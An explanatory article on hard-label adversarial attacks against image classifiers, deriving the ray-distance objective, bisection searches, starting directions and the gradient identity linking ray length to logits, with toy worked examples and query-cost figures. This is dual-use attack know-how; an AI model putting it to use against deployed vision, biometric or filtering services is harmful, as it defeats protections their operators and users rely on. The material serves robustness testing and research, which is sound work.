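# Hard-label adversarial attacks on image classifiers: how distance to the decision boundary replaces access to logits

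## What a hard-label attacker sees, and why the usual objective fails

An image classifier takes an image and returns the name of a class. The image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually between 0 and 1. Inception-v3, a network that researchers have often attacked, accepts images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, so its input has 268,203 numbers. From these the network computes one real-valued score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability as the label. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the largest logit.

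Very small changes to an image's pixels can change the label a classifier predicts. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat in an image but labels the image a bus after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. The changed image is an adversarial example, and an algorithm that searches for one is an adversarial attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce one label that the attacker chose beforehand. The images that count as successes make up the adversarial region, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes.

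An attacker wants the change to be small, and two common measures of its size are the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two can differ widely. Shifting every pixel value in an Inception-v3 input by 0.05 gives an L∞ distortion of 0.05 and an L2 distortion of about 26, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a distortion of 1 in both. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such metric matches human perception perfectly, but use these norms because most earlier work did.

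The attacker also wants to limit the number of queries, or images sent to the classifier for an answer, because queries take time and often money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites Clarifai's commercial image filter, which charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. An attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

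### Three levels of access

How many queries an attack needs depends mostly on what comes back from each one.

| Access | What one query returns | How the attacker obtains a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything the network computes, inner layers included | Exactly, by back-propagation |
| Score-based | The logits or the probabilities | Approximately, from differences between scores |
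| Hard-label | The top label | By neither of these routes |

A white-box attacker has the model itself, and can use back-propagation, the procedure that also trains neural networks, to compute every pixel's effect on the output in a single backward pass. According to the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, analysts assume this much access mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. Score-based and hard-label attackers can only send queries.

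Under the strict definition in *GuidedRay* (2026), the victim returns the top label, and the attacker has no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, logits, confidence scores or training data. Its targeted attacks need at least one starting image that the classifier already assigns to the target class, however little it resembles the original. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues found a starting image by drawing random noise until the classifier gave it a different label from the original image.

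The attack uses only whether the returned class makes the image adversarial, not which class it is. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reduce each answer to an indicator that equals 1 if the image lies in the adversarial region and 0 otherwise, so each query yields one bit.

Some real services do not exactly match any row of the table. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2018 that Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only a few top classes, and that these scores did not add up to one. Google Photos attached an ordered list of labels without scores.

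### The usual objective

The attacker's problem is easy to write down: find the smallest change δ to the original image x0 such that the classifier gives x0 + δ the desired label and every pixel stays within its permitted range. Standard optimisation algorithms cope badly with it, because the condition on the label is highly non-linear. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds, and added it to the distortion with a constant weight c:

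minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x0 + δ)

They compared seven candidates for f. The best and the worst differed by a factor of three in the distortion they led to, and the worst was cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly recommended. The most effective candidate used the logits directly. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, write out the version for untargeted attacks. With Z_i(x) for the logit of class i and y for the original label, and with an optional confidence setting at zero, it is

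f(x) = max(m(x), 0), where m(x) = Z_y(x) − max Z_i(x) over all i ≠ y.

The margin m is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive while the classifier still gives the original label and zero on the decision boundary. Past the boundary, the loss f stays at zero, so only the distortion is left to minimise. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls f the margin loss and describes this as its benefit.

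If the weight c is 0, the search never leaves x0, and if c is very large, the first steps go straight toward the boundary regardless of distortion. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest c that still produced a successful attack. In their comparison, this took 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, which is practical only for an attacker who can compute gradients quickly.

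### A gradient from scores

A score-based attacker can keep this objective and estimate its gradient. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) does this for services that return probabilities. It replaces the difference between two logits with the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities. These are equal because softmax divides the exponentials of all the logits by the same total, which cancels. It then estimates the gradient by finite differences, moving one pixel value up and down by a small step h and dividing the resulting difference in the loss by 2h.

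A toy classifier is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that an image has two pixels, a and b, and that there are two classes, with logits 3a + b for "cat" and a + 2b + 0.5 for "dog". The margin of "cat" is then 2a − b − 0.5. The original image is (0.6, 0.3), its margin is 0.4, and its label is "cat". With h = 0.01 the attacker sends four queries:

| Image sent | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
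| (0.61, 0.30) | 0.42 | cat |
| (0.59, 0.30) | 0.38 | cat |
| (0.60, 0.31) | 0.39 | cat |
| (0.60, 0.29) | 0.41 | cat |

The small differences between the margins are enough to estimate how the margin changes with each pixel. The estimate is (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.02 = 2 for the first pixel and (0.39 − 0.41) / 0.02 = −1 for the second. The margin therefore falls fastest when the attacker lowers a by twice as much as they raise b. This direction reaches the boundary at its closest point, (0.44, 0.38), an L2 distance of about 0.18 away.

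The same procedure works on real images but needs many model evaluations. Chen and colleagues count 536,406 for one full gradient on Inception-v3, two for each input value. They avoided most of these by updating only a small batch of pixel values at a time. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a figure of 120,001 evaluations for one image with the one-sided version of the method, which needs fewer. It also states that the attacker must have the logits or probabilities, because the predicted label is not enough.

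### The same queries with labels only

Now cover the middle column of the table. The four answers are "cat", "cat", "cat" and "cat".

Cheng and colleagues describe how hard labels turn the loss into a step function. A hard label amounts to a score of 1 for the winning class and 0 for every other. With these scores in place of the logits, the margin loss is 1 wherever the classifier returns "cat" and 0 wherever it returns "dog", and it changes only at the decision boundary. All four queries give a loss of 1, so both differences are zero, and so is the estimated gradient. On Inception-v3, the attacker could use all 536,406 queries and receive the same label every time.

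A larger step does not fix the method. With h = 0.3, lowering the first pixel changes the label to "dog", and the estimate for that pixel becomes 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. But changing the second pixel in either direction still has no effect, so the estimate misses half of the gradient. The 1.7 is also arbitrary, because any other step long enough to cross the boundary would have given a different number.

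The estimates improve right next to the boundary. At the point (0.402, 0.30) the margin is only 0.004, and with h = 0.01 the label changes when a goes down and when b goes up. The estimates are 50 and −50, which have the correct signs but meaningless sizes, since the true values are 2 and −1. In this example, a step of 0.01 works only within about 0.009 of the boundary. With a step of 0.001, all four queries around the same point return "cat" again. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) identifies this as the central difficulty of the setting, because labels flip only near the boundary and so make the objective discontinuous.

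The full objective works even less well than the loss alone. Where the loss is flat, only the distortion term has a slope, so descent moves towards x0. If it starts on the "cat" side, it shrinks the change to the image to zero. If it starts on the "dog" side, moving towards x0 helps until the image crosses the boundary and loses the adversarial label. Cheng and colleagues conclude that minimising such a function requires combinatorial search, which they consider almost impossible in so many dimensions.

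### Why study so poor a setting

One reason is that some services return only the label. Brendel and colleagues had in mind autonomous cars, face identification and voice assistants, where an outsider can observe only the final decision. Xu and colleagues say the same of cloud vision services and biometric recognisers, and *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) says that widely used applications typically provide only the label.

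The evidence for this claim is mostly examples rather than counts, and some of the examples weaken it. Clarifai's services returned confidence scores when Brendel and colleagues attacked them, but the researchers withheld the scores from their algorithm. It is also unclear how many real attackers use optimisation. In a study that NIST describes, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

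The other reason seems stronger to me-free scrutiny of deployed services aside: robustness tests need attacks that do not depend on gradients.

A failed attack proves little about a model, because a better one may still succeed. Attacks that follow gradients can also fail because of gradient masking, which *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines as anything in a defence, intended or not, that makes the model's gradients less useful. A model with masked gradients looks robust but often remains vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients.

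Defensive distillation is the best-known example of a defense that makes the loss gradient vanish. The defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities. In both rounds of training, the defender divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, then removes it before using the second network. The logits that reach the softmax are then much larger than during training, so the probabilities saturate at 0 and 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes. Distillation reduced the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the logits directly and succeeded on every image.

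Brendel and colleagues tested distilled networks with their Boundary Attack, which walks along the decision boundary using only the predicted labels. It found adversarial examples on these networks, where a simple gradient attack failed. They describe the distortions as fairly similar with and without distillation. That description fits MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the median squared distortion per pixel rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042. It fits CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, less well, because the squared distortion more than doubled, making the distance about 1.5 times as long.

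Brendel and colleagues point out that some training methods leave a sharp-edged plateau around each image, where finite differences of the scores are as useless as the gradient itself. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) states that black-box attacks are unaffected by gradient masking because they have no access to gradients, which therefore looks too broad for score-based attacks. A hard-label attack, by contrast, does not rely on the slope of the scores.

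Some models have no ordinary gradient. Cheng and colleagues attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no splits, so even an attacker with full access has nothing to differentiate. Binarized neural networks are a related case. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), their apparent advantage over ordinary networks sometimes comes from stronger gradient masking.

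### Getting a number out of labels

Optimisation needs a quantity that changes gradually as the attacker changes the image. A single label does not supply one, but several labels together can. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to an image many times and measured how robust the target label was to the noise. When only the top label is visible, this measure is the share of noisy copies that the classifier still assigns to the target class. They used this share, which can take many values between 0 and 1, as a stand-in for the missing probability.

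This stand-in requires many more queries than full scores do. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 reported in 2018, with an L∞ limit of 0.05, the median number of queries rose from 11,550 with full scores to 2.7 million with the top label alone, and the success rate fell from 99.2% to 90%. At the Clarifai price, this raises the cost of attacking one image from about $22 to almost $6,500. NIST now says recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though it does not tie that number to targeted attacks or to Inception-v3.

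The noise also has to reach the boundary. In the toy example, noise of up to 0.1 per pixel around the original image never brings the margin below 0.1, so every noisy copy is labeled "cat" and the share stays at exactly 1. The attacker needs a real-valued quantity that can be computed from labels alone and still varies when the original image is far from the boundary. Cheng and colleagues chose the distance from the original image to the adversarial region along a given direction.

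## The attack rewritten as a search for the shortest ray

The original image x0 and a direction θ define a ray, a straight line that starts at x0. An attacker can send the classifier images from further and further along the ray. The first ones get the original label. If the ray enters the adversarial region, the label changes at some distance from x0, and this distance depends on θ. The attacker can therefore compare directions by this distance, even if x0 lies so deep inside its class that every image near it has the same label.

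Cheng and colleagues made this distance the objective of their attack in 2018. With A for the adversarial region, the ray distance is

g(θ) = inf { λ > 0 : x0 + λθ/‖θ‖ ∈ A }

and the attack consists of minimising g(θ) over all directions θ other than zero. Dividing θ by its Euclidean length ‖θ‖ leaves a step of length one, so λ is the L2 distance from x0. The infimum, written inf, is the greatest number that no member of the set falls below. Only the direction of θ matters, because θ and 2θ define the same ray. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, admit only vectors of length one, while Xu and colleagues admit every vector except zero, but the problem is the same.

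Cheng and colleagues wrote "argmin" where the formula above has "inf", and Chen and Gu (2020) kept that notation in *RayS*. Taken literally, it is wrong. The argmin of a function is the input at which the function is smallest, and the condition here equals 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, so it is smallest where the attack fails. Everyone means the smallest λ at which the attack succeeds, which Liu and colleagues write as a minimum.

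The set of distances at which the attack succeeds may have no minimum. Suppose the label changes at a distance of 2, where the two largest logits are equal, and the classifier breaks ties in favour of the original class. The attack then succeeds at every distance greater than 2 but not at 2 itself. This set has no smallest member, because there is always a smaller distance that is still greater than 2. Its infimum is 2, as it would be if ties were broken the other way. The infimum is also defined for rays that never reach the adversarial region, for which the set is empty and the infimum is +∞ by convention.

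*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* proves two facts about any finite ray distance g(θ), assuming the margin varies continuously and is positive at x0. First, g(θ) is greater than zero, because the margin stays positive for at least a short way along every ray. Second, the margin is exactly zero at distance g(θ). If it were negative there, it would already be negative slightly earlier, and the ray would have entered the adversarial region before g(θ). If it were positive, it would stay positive slightly further out, and the ray could not have reached the region yet. An attacker who measures g(θ) therefore knows the margin of the image at that distance without having seen any logits.

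In a targeted attack, A contains only the images with the chosen label. A ray may pass through several other classes before it reaches that one, so g(θ) may be larger than the distance to the first decision boundary on the ray. In an untargeted attack, the two distances are always equal.

### An example with a straight boundary

An example image has two inputs and a margin of 10 at x0. Raising the first input by 1 adds 3 to the margin, and raising the second by 1 adds 4, so the margin has the constant gradient w = (3, 4). For now, the inputs can take any value.

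At a distance λ along a unit vector θ, the margin is 10 + λ(w · θ), where w · θ = 3θ₁ + 4θ₂ is the change in the margin per unit of distance. The margin reaches zero only if w · θ is negative, at λ = 10 / (−w · θ).

| Direction θ | w · θ | Ray distance g(θ) | Change to the image at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −5 | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| (0, −1) | −4 | 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | 3.33 | (−3.33, 0) |
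| (1, 0) | +3 | infinite | none |

Every image within a distance of 2 from x0 has the original label, but the ray distances differ between the four directions. The distance is shorter where the margin falls faster, so ordering the directions by distance ranks them correctly.

No direction reaches the boundary in a distance shorter than 2. The margin falls by at most the length of w per unit of distance, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. It falls this fast only in the direction opposite to w, which meets the boundary at a right angle. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) notes that the smallest change that reaches a neural network's boundary is also perpendicular to the boundary at the point of arrival. In the example, exactly half of all directions point away from the boundary or run parallel to it, so their distance is infinite.

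### Why the shortest ray gives the smallest change

The original task was to find the smallest change δ that makes x0 + δ adversarial. Let D be the infimum of the L2 norm ‖δ‖ over all changes that do this. Then D equals the infimum of g(θ) over all directions θ. The two-part proof assumes only that x0 is not adversarial.

For any successful change δ, the ray from x0 in the direction of δ reaches the adversarial point x0 + δ at distance ‖δ‖, so g(δ) is at most ‖δ‖. Since this holds for every successful change, the infimum of g is at most D.

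Now take any direction θ for which g(θ) is finite. Since g(θ) is an infimum, the ray contains adversarial images at distances from x0 arbitrarily close to g(θ). Each of these distances is the size of a successful change to x0, so none is smaller than D, and g(θ) is therefore at least D. This holds for every direction, so the infimum of g is at least D, and the two are equal. If no image is adversarial, both are infinite.

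Every change to the image has a direction and a length. For a fixed direction θ, the best length is g(θ), which the attacker can measure, so the attacker only has to search for the direction. For the best direction θ*, the adversarial image is x0 + g(θ*)θ*/‖θ*‖, or a point just beyond it if the classifier gives ties to the original class.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's internals or the shape of its boundary, so it covers decision trees as well as neural networks. Finding the shortest ray is no easier in principle than the original problem, because a method that always found it would solve both. But the attacker can now reduce a real number instead of working with a label that either changes or does not. The search also has no constraint on the label, so it does not need the weight c that Carlini and Wagner had to tune for every image. The proof does not address how smoothly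 g varies with θ, or what an attack can do where g jumps or becomes infinite.

Every measured direction comes with an adversarial image, so an attacker who runs out of queries still has a result, though with a larger distortion than they wanted. For this reason, *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh et al., 2019) mainly compares attacks by their median distortion after a given number of queries.

### Other norms and pixel limits

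The definition measures distance in the L2 norm because it divides θ by its Euclidean length. Dividing by a different norm of θ gives the distance in that norm, and the proof carries over unchanged. An attacker who has measured the L2 distance can convert it to another norm without further queries. For example, the L∞ size of the same change is g(θ) multiplied by the largest absolute entry of θ and divided by the Euclidean length of θ.

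But the best direction usually depends on the norm. In the example, reaching the boundary along (−0.6, −0.8) changes the image by (−1.2, −1.6), which has an L∞ size of 1.6. The direction (−1, −1) lowers both inputs equally and reaches the boundary when each has fallen by 10/7, or about 1.43. That is the smallest possible L∞ change, though its L2 size is 2.02, compared with 2 for the first direction. An attack that minimized only Euclidean distance would therefore choose the first direction and miss the smaller L∞ change.

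Chen and Gu avoid this conflict by allowing only directions whose entries are all 1 or −1. With d inputs, every such direction has a Euclidean length of √d, so moving a distance r along it changes each input by exactly r/√d. Among these directions, the one with the shortest L2 distance to the boundary therefore also has the smallest L∞ change.

Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues add these limits to the definition of g, so a ray ends where it would leave the permitted range. The proof still works because the permitted images form a box that contains x0, so if x0 + δ lies in the box, the straight line between them does too. Chen and Gu instead treat clipping as part of the model. They let the ray continue past the limits, and clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

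The two conventions can give different distances for the same direction. Suppose the second input in the example can fall by only 1 before it reaches its lower limit. Along (−0.6, −0.8), this happens at λ = 1.25, where the margin is 3.75. If the ray ends there, its distance is infinite. With clipping, the second input stays at its limit while the first continues to fall, and the margin reaches zero at λ = 3.33. The clipped image then differs from x0 by (−2, −1), which has an L2 norm of 2.24. Since λ overstates the distortion by almost half, an attacker who clips should measure the distance from x0 to the clipped image instead.

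The smallest distance is the same under both conventions. Clipping only moves values back towards x0, so the true change is never larger than λ. The smallest permitted change, (−2, −1) in this example, lies on a ray that reaches the boundary at a distance of 2.24 without clipping.

### Measuring one distance

One query at distance λ shows whether that point on the ray is adversarial. If the ray enters the adversarial region once and stays there, the query also shows whether g(θ) is larger or smaller than λ. An attacker who knows one distance with the original label and a larger one with an adversarial label can then close in on the boundary by binary search. They query the midpoint, keep the half that contains the label change, and repeat until the interval is short enough.

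For a new direction, the attacker must first find such an interval. Cheng and colleagues query the ray at equal steps α, 2α, 3α and so on until the label changes, so the boundary lies between the last two queries. Along (−1, 0) in the example, steps of 0.5 give the first adversarial label at 3.5, on the seventh query. Halving the interval from 3.0 to 3.5 nine times then brings its width below 0.001, for a total of 16 queries. Steps of 0.05 would take 73 queries, 67 to find the interval and six to bisect it. Along (1, 0), the search would never end without a limit on the distance.

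If the direction leads to an image that the attacker already knows to be adversarial, the distance to that image limits the search, and the attacker can skip the steps and bisect at once. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), one of the methods that move along the boundary, bisects the line between the original image and an adversarial one and stops on the adversarial side. If the known image were at a distance of 5 on the ray along (−1, 0), the attacker would need 13 halvings for the same precision.

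Most measurements in an attack are not of entirely new directions. The attacker changes θ slightly, expects the distance to change only slightly too, and can use the previous distance v as a guess. Cheng and colleagues have a local routine for this case:

1. Query the new ray at distance v.
2. If the label is still the original one, increase the distance by 1% at a time until the label is adversarial. If the label is already adversarial, decrease the distance by 1% at a time until the original label returns.
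3. Bisect between the guess and the last distance queried until the interval is no longer than the tolerance.
4. Return the upper end of the interval.

The upper end is the side on which the attacker has seen an adversarial label, so the result always belongs to a successful image.

Suppose that the attacker measures the direction (−1, 0) with a starting guess of 3.2 and a tolerance of 0.001. The true distance is 3.3333. The query at 3.2 returns the original label, and so do those at 3.232, 3.264, 3.297 and 3.330. The sixth query, at 3.363, is adversarial. Bisection then starts from the interval between 3.2 and 3.363:

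| Query | Distance | Label | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.2816 | original | 3.2816–3.3632 |
| 8 | 3.3224 | original | 3.3224–3.3632 |
| 9 | 3.3428 | adversarial | 3.3224–3.3428 |
| 10 | 3.3326 | original | 3.3326–3.3428 |
| 11 | 3.3377 | adversarial | 3.3326–3.3377 |
| 12 | 3.3352 | adversarial | 3.3326–3.3352 |
| 13 | 3.3339 | adversarial | 3.3326–3.3339 |
| 14 | 3.3333 | original | 3.3333–3.3339 |

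The routine returns 3.3339, which is 0.0006 too long, after six queries to find the interval and eight to bisect it. (The last distance in the table is 3.33326 before rounding, just short of the boundary.)

Two of the fourteen queries are unnecessary. The routine keeps the starting guess as the lower end of the interval, although the fifth query already returned the original label at 3.330. Bisecting from 3.330 would take six halvings instead of eight.

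A closer guess saves more queries. From 3.4, which is only 2% too long, the routine needs three queries to find the interval and seven to bisect it. A poor guess takes many more, since doubling a distance requires 70 steps of 1%. But each further bisection query halves the error, so a tolerance ten times as fine adds only three or four queries.

Fourteen queries per distance is still a lot when the attacker may need to measure thousands of distances. In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng and colleagues say that each binary search takes tens of queries, which is why the original attack needed roughly 20,000 queries for a single image. Their attack avoids most of these searches.

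### Where the first ray comes from

Untargeted attacks often start from random directions. In *Sign-OPT*, the attacker measures g along 100 of them and keeps the one with the shortest distance. This start is also an option in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure*. Measuring all 100 directions in full would take about 1,500 queries, at roughly 15 per direction.

Most of these queries are avoidable. Once the attacker has measured the distance along one ray, a single query at the shortest distance so far along each new ray shows whether that direction is better. The attacker measures the new distance only if it is. Among random directions, the k-th beats all earlier ones with probability 1/k. For 100 directions, these probabilities add up to about 5.2, so the attacker expects to measure about five distances and can finish with fewer than 200 queries.

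The best of 100 random directions is still a poor one. With a straight boundary, the ray distance is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between θ and the best direction. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* proves that the square of the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages 1/d. Inception-v3 has 268,203 inputs, so a typical cosine is about 1/518, and the best of 100 random rays would be around 200 times as long as the shortest one. This figure is only a rough guide, because real boundaries curve and pixel limits cut rays short, but it explains why nearly all of the reduction in distance comes from the search that follows the choice of a starting direction.

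Random directions are of little use in a targeted attack because a random ray may never reach the target class. The attacker therefore picks an image that the classifier assigns to the target class and uses the direction from x0 to this image. The ray distance is then finite and no greater than the distance between the two images. Cheng and colleagues drew on 100 training images of the target class in *Sign-OPT*. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* uses one image per target class for all the attacks it compares, so that none benefits from a better starting image.

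The distance can be finite at the start and infinite later. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* describes a slightly altered direction that still reaches the target class on the attacked model. The same direction misses the target class on another model, where the boundaries have a different shape, so the distance there is infinite.

Liu and colleagues list the usual starting directions as random noise, random images and the all-ones direction, which brightens the image by raising every pixel value by the same amount. They object that all three ignore what researchers know about classifiers' weaknesses and are hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries. An attacker with so few queries could not compare 100 random directions, and better-informed starts matter much more.

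### Rays that cross the boundary more than once

Bisection finds g(θ) reliably only if the ray never leaves the adversarial region after entering it. In an untargeted attack, this holds for every direction exactly when the region of the original class is star-shaped about x0, meaning that the line segment from x0 to any point in the region stays inside the region.

Real classifiers do not always satisfy this condition. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified ship images in a test set. The network returned "ship" along the whole line for 89% of the pairs. In the other 11%, the line leaves the class and comes back, so it crosses the boundary at least twice. The paper calls the "ship" region star-shaped, but the region cannot be star-shaped about either image in any of these pairs. The 11% figure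 comes from one class of one network and from lines that lead to another ship, whereas an attacker looks for directions that lead out of the class, so it is not an error rate for attacks.

Suppose the images on a ray are adversarial between distances 2.2 and 2.6 and again from 4.7 onwards. The correct ray distance is 2.2. An attacker who moves outwards in steps of 1 gets the original label at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an adversarial one at 5. Bisection between 4 and 5 then gives 4.7, more than twice the correct value. Steps of 0.3 would land inside the first adversarial stretch at 2.4, and bisection would then give 2.2. Any step shorter than that stretch must land in it, but the attacker does not know the stretch's length beforehand.

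Without coarse steps, the result depends on where the midpoints fall. If the attacker bisects between 0 and 5, the first query, at 2.5, is adversarial, and the search ends at 2.2. If they bisect between 0 and 6, the first query, at 3, has the original label, so the search discards everything below 3 and ends at 4.7. The local routine has the same weakness. From a guess of 5, it moves inwards by 1% at a time until it gets the original label just below 4.7, then stops. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to *Sign-OPT* that binary search works only in a small local region and that the general case needs a fine-grained search first.

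Chen and Gu skip the coarse search. For each new direction, they send one query at the shortest distance found so far. If the query returns the original label, they drop the direction, assuming that its distance to the boundary can't be shorter. Otherwise they bisect between zero and the shortest distance so far. Both steps can go wrong on a ray that crosses the boundary several times. If the shortest distance so far were 3, the query at 3 would return the original label, and they would drop the ray in the example although it reaches the adversarial region at 2.2. The method still saves many queries, since most directions then take one instead of a dozen or more.

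In a targeted attack, a ray can also enter the target class and then leave it for a third class, so points beyond the target region fail the test just as points before it do. If the starting guess lies beyond the region, the local routine moves outwards, away from the crossing, and may never get an adversarial label.

When these searches return a distance, it can be longer than g(θ) but never shorter. Bisection always keeps an adversarial image at the upper end of its interval, so the image it returns fools the classifier. An attacker who reports a distortion of 4.7 has an adversarial image at that distance, even if there is another at 2.2 on the same ray. A shorter measured distance therefore always means an adversarial image with less distortion.

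The error matters more to someone testing a model's robustness. The measured distance shows that the model fails at 4.7, but not that it withstands smaller changes in that direction. More queries make a missed crossing less likely but don't rule it out, because an adversarial stretch can always be narrower than the gap between two queries.

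## Why the distance can stand in for the logits

The change in θ that shortens the ray fastest also lowers the margin fastest at the point where the ray meets the boundary. An attacker can therefore find this change by measuring ray distances, without seeing the margin. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* proves that the two changes are the same from the fact that the margin is zero at the end of every finite ray.

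### The gradient of the distance

Let θ̂ be θ/‖θ‖, the unit vector along the ray, and let h(θ, λ) be the margin at distance λ along it, so that h(θ, λ) = m(x0 + λθ̂). At λ = g(θ), h is zero. If the attacker turns the ray slightly, its length has to change by just enough to bring the margin back to zero:

∇_θ h + (∂h/∂λ) ∇g = 0, and therefore ∇g = −∇_θ h / (∂h/∂λ)

Here ∇_θ h is the gradient of the margin with respect to θ with λ fixed, and ∂h/∂λ is the rate at which the margin changes with distance along the ray. The implicit function theorem justifies the step as long as ∂h/∂λ is not zero, because every direction close to θ then has exactly one distance close to g(θ) at which the margin is zero, and this distance is a differentiable function of the direction. The margin falls from positive to negative at the crossing, so ∂h/∂λ is negative and ∇g is a positive multiple of ∇_θ h.

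Both rates depend on ∇m, the gradient of the margin with respect to the image, at the end of the ray. Moving outwards changes the image along θ̂, so ∂h/∂λ = ∇m · θ̂. A small change to θ has one part along the ray, which only alters the length of θ, and one part perpendicular to it, which turns the ray. Turning shifts the endpoint sideways by the perpendicular part times g/‖θ‖. With I for the identity matrix, the matrix I − θ̂θ̂ᵀ removes from a vector its component along the ray, and the result is

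∇g(θ) = −(g(θ)/‖θ‖) · (I − θ̂θ̂ᵀ)∇m / (∇m · θ̂)

In the example with the straight boundary, the margin is 10 at x0 and ∇m is (3, 4) everywhere. Along θ = (−1, 0) the distance is 3.33 and ∇m · θ̂ is −3. Removing the component along the ray from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), so

∇g = −3.33 · (0, 4) / (−3) = (0, 4.44)

The geometry gives the same number. Turning the ray from (−1, 0) to (−1, −0.01) moves its endpoint down by 0.0333, which lowers the margin there by 4 × 0.0333 = 0.133. The margin falls by 3 per unit of distance along the ray, so the boundary is closer by 0.133 / 3 = 0.044, which is 4.4 times the size of the turn.

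An attacker can estimate this gradient from distances alone. The ray along (−1, 0.01) has length 3.3785 and the ray along (−1, −0.01) has length 3.2896. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives 4.45. Finite differences of the distance work here even though x0 is 2 away from the nearest adversarial image, whereas finite differences of the labels gave zero unless the image lay next to the boundary.

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of ∇g from θ. A step size of 0.3 turns (−1, 0) into (−1, −1.33), and the distance drops from 3.33 to 2. The new vector is parallel to (−0.6, −0.8), the direction of the nearest boundary point. This step size happens to reach that direction exactly, but any small step would have turned the ray toward it. At (−0.6, −0.8), ∇m has no component perpendicular to the ray, so ∇g is zero and descent stops.

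The identity also works in reverse. Solving it for ∇m gives

∇m = (∇m · θ̂) · (θ̂ − (‖θ‖/g) ∇g)

The attacker can measure everything in the second bracket. In the example, the bracket equals (−1, −1.33), and reversing its sign gives a vector parallel to (3, 4). The factor in front is negative, but the attacker does not know its size. The attacker can therefore use labels to find the direction of the margin's gradient at the boundary, but not its length. On a surrogate model, where back-propagation gives ∇m, the attacker can use the identity in reverse to compute ∇g without finite differences.

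### When the identity holds

The theorem assumes that x0 has a positive margin, the ray distance is finite, the margin is continuously differentiable, and ∂h/∂λ is nonzero at the crossing. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* calls these assumptions rather weak and points out that common network architectures are continuously differentiable almost everywhere.

Smoothness almost everywhere is weaker than the theorem's assumption, but the proof does not need the full assumption. It uses derivatives only near the end of the ray, where the implicit function theorem describes how a single crossing moves as the ray turns. Because g is the distance to the first crossing, the proof must also rule out a new crossing closer to x0, and continuity is enough for that. Between x0 and a point just short of the original crossing, the margin stays above some positive value, so a small enough turn of the ray cannot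 bring it down to zero. Kinks in the margin on the way to the boundary therefore do not invalidate the result.

If the margin has a kink at the endpoint, g may have no gradient at that direction. For example, the margin has a kink wherever the two highest-scoring wrong classes tie, and the boundary can have a corner there. The slope of g can then differ between the two sides of the corner.

The condition on ∂h/∂λ excludes rays that graze the boundary. If the adversarial region is a disc of radius 1 whose centre is 2 away from x0, a ray aimed at the centre meets the boundary at a distance of 1. A ray 20° to the side meets it at 1.15, and one at 29° meets it at 1.50. At 30° the ray touches the disc at 1.73, and at larger angles it misses. The denominator ∇m · θ̂ shrinks to zero as the angle approaches 30°, so the gradient of g grows without limit just before the distance jumps to infinity.

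However, g can be smooth even when the derivative is zero. If a two-class model's margin were the cube of the one in the straight-boundary example, its gradient would be zero on the whole boundary, and the identity would give 0/0. But the cube has the same sign as the original margin, so every label and ray distance would stay the same, and g would be just as smooth.

### What labels leave undetermined

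Two classifiers that return the same label for every image have the same ray distances, so hard-label queries cannot distinguish them. For example, multiplying all the logits by 10 changes no label, and the factor cancels in the identity because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Removing the temperature after defensive distillation also multiplies all the logits by a constant, so it leaves every ray distance unchanged.

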